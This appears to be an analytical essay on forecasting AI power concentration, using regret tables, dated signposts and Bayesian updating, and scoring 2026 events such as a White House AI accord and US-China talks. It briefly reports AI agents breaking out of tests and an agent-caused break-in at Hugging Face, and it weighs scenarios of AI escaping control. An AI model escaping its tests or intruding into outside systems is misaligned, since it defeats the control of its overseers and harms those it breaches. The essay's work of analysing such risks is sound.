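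More generally, decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone states them. Suppose that buying AI from several suppliers would halve the chance of permanent rule by a few, and that a government considers such rule 100 times as bad as the cost of the policy. If p is the chance of such rule without the policy, the policy is worth its cost when p × 0.5 × 100 is greater than 1, that is, when p is above 2 per cent. A minister who accepts the other numbers but rejects the policy is acting as if p were below 2 per cent. A minister who refuses to name a number still makes that judgement, but it is harder for others to question.

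Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the 100 and the 0.5 are guesses too, so the calculation still depends on guesswork. They could also say that a minister may reject the policy because the public hasn't accepted the reasons for it. The reply therefore shows that officials have to judge the risk, but not that they should rely on a particular expert's estimate of it.

Uncertainty doesn't justify doing nothing, either. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development, and that restrictions would probably increase the risk. In a comment on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of this if the risk was so hard to estimate. Another reader of the original essay raised a problem for both sides. Policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, but it isn't clear what an estimate for AI assumes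 about everyone else's precautions. An astronomer can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable as part of building a product, so there is no obvious equivalent assumption for AI.

An essay in Breakthrough Journal, by two long-standing critics of environmental alarmism, recommends looking closely at the supposed paths to catastrophe and at the assumptions behind precise-looking numbers. This is a good reason to publish the steps behind a forecast as well as the final probability. A critic who thinks that armies will always need human mechanics can then change that input and see how much the result changes, which he couldn't do if given only a final figure of 10 per cent.

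### Choosing a policy without a trusted number

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Englander adds that such policies should also help if the risk is high. One way to look for them is to score each policy in several futures, without deciding how likely each future is.

The scores below are invented, and 100 is the best result. A policy's regret in a given future is the gap between its score and the best score any policy gets in that future.

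| Policy | AI progress slows | A few people control obedient AI | AI escapes control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 90 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| Several suppliers, and staff who can take over from AI | 85 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| One national AI project | 70 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Halt to frontier development | 55 | 55 | 60 | 35 |

Requiring several suppliers and keeping trained staff has the smallest worst-case regret. Little is lost if AI progress slows, since backup staff are also useful in a power cut, and the policy helps a lot if someone tries to seize power. A single national project does better if the main danger is that AI escapes control, but it is the worst choice if the main danger is the person in charge.

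The scores also show how accurate a probability would have to be. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a few people control obedient AI, a halt is better than the supplier rules only if the chance of AI escaping control is above about 42 per cent. People who put the chance of escape at 1 per cent and people who put it at 20 per cent could therefore agree on the supplier rules. They could also agree to prepare the inspections and legal powers that a halt would need, since those take years to set up and a government can leave them unused.

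The agreement depends on the scores, however. If AI escaping control could kill everyone, many people would say the third column should count for much more. If its scores counted ten times as much, a halt would become the better policy once the chance of escape passed about 8 per cent. Estimates of 3 and 12 per cent would then lead to different policies, and the government would have to judge which was closer to the truth.

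## Checking the forecast against events

Any probability given in 2026 will need revising by 2030, after four more years of elections, court rulings and new AI models. People may take each event as support for what they already believed. A government task force on AI, for example, will look like a power grab to someone worried about dictators and like overdue supervision to someone who trusts the government. Signposts help prevent this because the forecaster decides what an event would mean before knowing whether it will happen.

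### Writing a signpost

"By the end of 2029, one company controls more than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI" is a good signpost because it has a deadline, a threshold and a source of data that the forecaster doesn't control. "AI companies become too powerful" is too vague to be a signpost because it has none of these.

The event must also be more likely under one outcome than another. The simplest comparison is between accountable control, in which the public keeps the final say over powerful AI, and concentration, in which a few people gain it. The forecaster imagines each future and writes down an estimate of how likely the event would be in it. Even a dramatic event is not a signpost if the two estimates are about the same.

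These ten signposts would suit a forecast about the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. The thresholds are judgements, and a cautious forecaster might make them stricter.

| By the end of | Event and threshold | Source of data | More likely under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | An outside auditor's findings lead a frontier developer to delay a model by at least 30 days | Auditor's published report | Accountable control |
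| 2028 | The European Commission fines a frontier developer, which pays or changes its model within a year | Commission decisions and EU court records | Accountable control |
| 2029 | American law requires audits of frontier models by auditors whom the companies do not choose | Congressional records | Accountable control |
| 2029 | One company controls more than half of the world's AI computing power | Epoch AI | Concentration |
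| 2030 | One supplier receives over 80 per cent of what a G7 army or interior ministry spends on AI | Budgets and audit office reports | Concentration |
| 2031 | American and Chinese inspectors have each visited a data centre in the other country and published their findings | Inspection reports | Accountable control |
| 2032 | A G7 government allows armed machines to use force at home without an officer approving each use | Laws and police rules | Concentration |
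| 2033 | Income taxes and social security contributions fall below a third of a G7 country's tax revenue | OECD revenue statistics | Concentration |
| 2034 | A G7 ministry switches off its AI as a test and cannot restore payments within seven days | Audit office reports | Rule by AI |
| 2035 | A newly elected G7 government changes the aims of the AI that makes most benefit decisions, within a year of taking office | Election results and the system's published instructions | Accountable control |

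None of these events would settle the question. Officials might never enforce a law on audits, and a company with most of the world's chips could still obey the courts. The list is also of little use for China, where outsiders can't see most of the records needed to check it.

The forecaster should also decide in advance how to treat a source that stops publishing, because a government hiding its accounts would be a sign that power is becoming more concentrated.

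### From an event to a new probability

A 10 per cent chance of concentration is the same as odds of 1 to 9. Suppose an event happens that is twice as likely under concentration as under accountable control. The forecaster doubles the first number, which gives odds of 2 to 9, or two chances in 11. The probability has risen to about 18 per cent. The general rule is:

new odds = old odds × P(event | concentration) / P(event | accountable control)

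If an event has a 40 per cent chance of happening under concentration and a 20 per cent chance under accountable control, its occurrence changes the forecast as much as that of an event with chances of 4 and 2 per cent, because the ratio is two in both cases. The effects differ if the deadline passes without the event. In the first case, the chance of no event was 60 per cent under concentration and 80 per cent under accountable control, a ratio of 0.75, so the forecast probability of concentration falls from 10 to 7.7 per cent. In the second case, it falls only to 9.8 per cent. Rare events are therefore poor signposts for a forecaster who hopes to learn from a decade in which they don't happen.

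If an event is equally likely under both outcomes, the likelihood ratio is one and the odds don't change. The American midterm elections of November 2026 are an example. The president's party lost ground, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* mentions. Voters were still in charge in 2026, but a country heading for concentration in 2038 would probably have had the same election, because presidents' parties usually lose seats in midterms and no AI system was yet in a position to make the result meaningless. Record spending on data centres doesn't help a forecaster tell which outcome is coming either, though it may help in estimating how soon.

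Counting the same news several times is another easy mistake. A government might sign an agreement with AI companies, appoint officials to supervise it, and then announce a meeting between the two. If each announcement seemed 1.2 times as likely under concentration as without it, applying that factor three times would raise a 10 per cent forecast of concentration to 16 per cent. But the later two announcements follow almost automatically from the first, so the forecast should be closer to 12 per cent.

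With all six outcomes, the forecaster multiplies each outcome's probability by the chance of the event under that outcome, then scales the results to total 100 per cent.

### The White House accord and its task force

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord on frontier AI. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord's four layers. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unexpected behaviour, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the other three layers.

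The accord is voluntary, but it could make companies more accountable. Its text suggests that its measures may eventually become law. Arnold & Porter add that regulators could sue a company for deceiving the public if it broke its promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have held the first board committee meetings by the January date.

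On the other hand, each company picks its own auditor and, as Görgen objected, owes no report to any public authority. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes an August meeting at the White House about rules for frontier models. The largest companies attended, while smaller laboratories were unhappy that they were not kept informed. If a president and a few companies were forming an alliance, one would expect them to settle rules in private.

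The signing should count as almost no evidence, because a government would want such an accord whether it meant to supervise the companies or to work with them against everybody else. Hiring auditors on time is only slightly more informative, because it is so easy. An auditor publicly embarrassing a client would be much better evidence.

The task force deserves more weight. Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency most likely to sue a company for breaking a promise.

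But the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Fortune also names the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the office that manages federal staff as members, so the group brings the army, the intelligence agencies and the civil service together under the president for decisions about AI. An elected leader would need those institutions to seize power with a company's help. Presidents routinely coordinate policy through their own staff, so the event is perhaps only 1.2 times as likely under concentration. Congress could reverse the effect by giving the task force's work to an agency that has to answer lawmakers' questions.

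### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to warn each other about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, said the next round would be in November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), from Taiwan's United Daily News, later gave the date as 27 November. In early December, no clear public confirmation showed that the session had taken place, so a forecaster should mark the result as unknown.

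Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

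The hopeful reading is that the United States and China will feel less need to race if they talk. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported a speech in which Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggested that they next discuss a more demanding topic, what developers must do before they release a system.

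Worryingly, the arrangement may depend on two men. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The military promise is aimed at preventing rule by AI and offers the public hardly any protection against rule by a few people, because a dictator who personally orders machines to fire on a crowd has still kept a human involved.

The American government tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips three days before the meeting. That step is consistent with either outcome. The talks should not change the odds until they produce something inspectors can check.

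### Laws in Europe, California and Illinois

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Giving a public body this power over the largest companies is a clear gain for accountable control. But the date had been in the AI Act since 2024, so forecasters who knew about it had already allowed for the change and should adjust their forecasts very little now that it has taken effect on time.

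The delay to other parts of the Act was new information. The EU has postponed duties for "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, policing and public benefits, from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028. Supporters can argue that technical standards weren't ready and that rules don't protect anyone if nobody can follow them. But the delay also gives ministries more time to build AI into their work before they have to explain how it works. This is slight evidence for concentration, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.05.

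California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to a state office, and it protects employees who reveal dangers. An Illinois law that took effect the same month forbids employers to use AI that discriminates and requires them to tell workers when decisions about them involve AI. Unlike the White House accord, both laws impose duties that someone outside the company can enforce.

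Those who expect concentration will point out that California's fines are capped at $1 million per violation, less than some companies earn in an hour. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The laws deserve a small weight in favour of accountable control, say 0.95. A court decision upholding one of them against a federal challenge would deserve more weight.

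### Company pauses and the staff letter

OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke out of tests. Stopping delays a company's work and costs it money, so the pauses show that people inside OpenAI could still put safety ahead of speed. But the company decided when to stop, and would decide when to restart, without needing anyone's permission. If a pause held back a product while staff kept using the model, it would widen the gap between the AI available to insiders and to outsiders. Taken together, these points barely change the forecast of who will govern. The pauses matter more to the separate question of whether AI systems will escape human control.

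In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their employers not to let the American military use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. It is encouraging that staff at rival companies publicly took the same side, since a plotter would need such people's help. Within days, OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract that it said respected both limits, though outsiders could not verify much of that claim.

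Pessimists argue that AI companies are automating their own research, so refusing may give the signatories much less leverage in a few years. They are right about 2035, but people willing to refuse in 2026 can still win protections that outlast their jobs. A ratio of 0.9 seems fair.

Warnings from industry leaders are weaker evidence, because the leaders give up little by making them. VOA reports that in November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. His warning would be more convincing if Meta gave something up as a result.

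### Adding up the year

The table gives a ratio for each development, with numbers above one favouring concentration, and the later event that would tell a forecaster more.

| Development in 2026 | Ratio | What would count for more |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | 1.0 | An auditor's criticism delays a model |
| Task force under the president | 1.2 | Congress gives its work to an independent agency, or the president gives it emergency powers |
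| US–China talks | 1.0 | Inspectors enter data centres |
| EU powers and delays | 1.05 | The Commission imposes a fine, or the EU delays the duties again |
| California and Illinois laws | 0.95 | A federal court upholds one or strikes it down |
| Company pauses | 1.0 | A public body decides when training may resume |
| Staff letter | 0.9 | A company gives up a contract because its staff object |

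These ratios multiply to about 1.08, which would move a 10 per cent forecast to 10.7 per cent. A forecaster who sees the task force as the start of an alliance between the president and the companies might give it a ratio of 2 instead, and would end up at about 17 per cent. But most of the year's political news was promises, meetings and appointments, which are common under governments heading in either direction. The evidence about AI capability in 2026 was far stronger, and it should have changed forecasts of timing much more than forecasts of who will rule.

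### How earlier scenarios have done

*Global Trends 2040*, published by the US National Intelligence Council in 2021, describes five scenarios. In the most hopeful, "Renaissance of Democracies", open societies led by the United States pull ahead in technology while repression stifles innovation in China and Russia. The version in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Scenarios for 2040* gives dates for a few of its claims. For example, China is stuck at middle incomes by 2029, and the United States and its allies are the established leaders in AI by the mid-2030s.

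The scenario was right that AI would advance quickly. But it lists AI alongside robotics, biotechnology and energy storage, and contains no claim about what AI could do that is specific enough to score. Its political forecasts look poor so far. The Government Office for Science judges that China has become the leader in open-weight models and ended America's uncontested lead in AI. In the scenario, Russia threatens to intervene in neighbouring countries as a last, desperate distraction, but Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine within a year of publication. The scenario also has autocracies retreating, but they overtook democracies in V-Dem's count.

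The council offered this scenario as one of five possibilities, and it has until 2040 to come true, so it would be unfair to call it a failed forecast. Two of the other scenarios look closer to the present. In "Competitive Coexistence", America and China trade heavily while competing for influence, and in "Separate Silos" the world splits into economic blocs. The Shenzhen summit, with its warm words and new chip restrictions, fits both. This is a weakness of scenario sets without signposts, because almost any event fits at least one scenario.

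When the UK Government Office for Science revised its 2023 scenarios in 2026, it kept nearly all of the critical uncertainties but completely rewrote the evidence behind them. METR's time horizon had risen from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The 2023 set included a scenario called "AI Disappoints". In its nearest 2026 equivalent, "Slow Burn", AI still becomes substantially better than today's.

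Politics had changed just as much, and less predictably. The Government Office for Science describes American policy as shifting from prioritising safety to prioritising growth, with little regulation. An election caused most of that shift, and nobody could have predicted it from trends in computing power. The drafters had asked the right questions in 2023, but their account of the world was out of date before they published it.

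*AI 2027* is the easiest of the three to grade because its predictions include numbers. AI Futures Project compared its own scenario with events and found that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later at about 75 per cent. The scenario's crucial decision comes in the autumn of 2027, about 30 months after publication. At the slower pace it would come in early 2029, and at the faster one in August 2028.

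A group that grades itself may be lenient about which predictions it counts, though this group did report that its forecast had been too fast. A result of 75 per cent is good for a story that many readers dismissed as science fiction. It doesn't show that the later chapters are right, because those depend on AI speeding up its own development and on what people then do.

The grade also doesn't cover the story's politics. In the scenario, China's leader starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and the best researchers gradually merge into one group, but competing Chinese companies were still releasing their own models that autumn, though a secret programme could exist alongside them. The scenario included neither a public accord between the White House and the AI companies in 2026 nor a Chinese-American dialogue on AI that year. So governments got publicly involved sooner than in the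 story, even though the technology arrived more slowly.

Three sets of scenarios are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest treating technical and political claims differently. When technology develops more slowly than predicted, a forecaster can often keep the same sequence of events and move the dates, as with *AI 2027*. A political error usually means that different people are making the decisions, so moving the dates won't fix it. A forecast for 2040 should therefore include several possible political outcomes, even when the trend in AI capabilities looks smooth.

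### Rules for revision

Capability data are worth checking every three months, because new models appear that often. Data on courts, elections and civil liberties need checking only once a year, because V-Dem and Freedom House publish annually and most monthly changes are noise. Between reviews, the forecaster should revise the odds only if a listed signpost is met or an unlisted event seems to at least double or halve them.

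It helps to wait a few weeks after an event before updating the forecast. Anyone who updated on the day Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in would have treated it as ordinary hacking, because OpenAI had not yet traced it to its own agents.

The person who made the forecast shouldn't decide whether a signpost has been met. Three judges would be enough, including at least one who disagrees with the forecast. They should vote separately before discussing the case, and publish their reasons. Neither forecasters who write about AI for a living nor people from AI companies should hold a majority, since the forecasters have reputations to protect and the companies have products to sell.

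The forecaster publishes each signpost with a date, its exact wording, and the probability of the event under each outcome. Nobody may change these afterwards. If the wording turns out to be ambiguous, the judges void the signpost, and the forecaster writes a better one that applies only to the future. Void signposts stay on the public list so that people can see if a forecaster is getting rid of inconvenient ones.

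The same applies when a data source changes its methods, as METR did in January 2026. A signpost tied to a measure like METR's time horizon should name the version, and judges should keep using that version for as long as anyone publishes it.

The November talks show why exact wording matters. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that China said the next round would be held in November, while the White House said the dialogue would meet "by November". If a forecaster had written "the two governments hold the dialogue by 30 November" and they met on 2 December, the judges would have to score it as missed. The forecaster would be tempted to call it close enough, because the score would seem petty. The signpost would be at fault for testing punctuality, since a two-day delay is almost no evidence about who will govern in 2040. A better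 signpost would be whether, by the end of 2027, either government had changed a rule, opened a site or delayed a model because of the talks.
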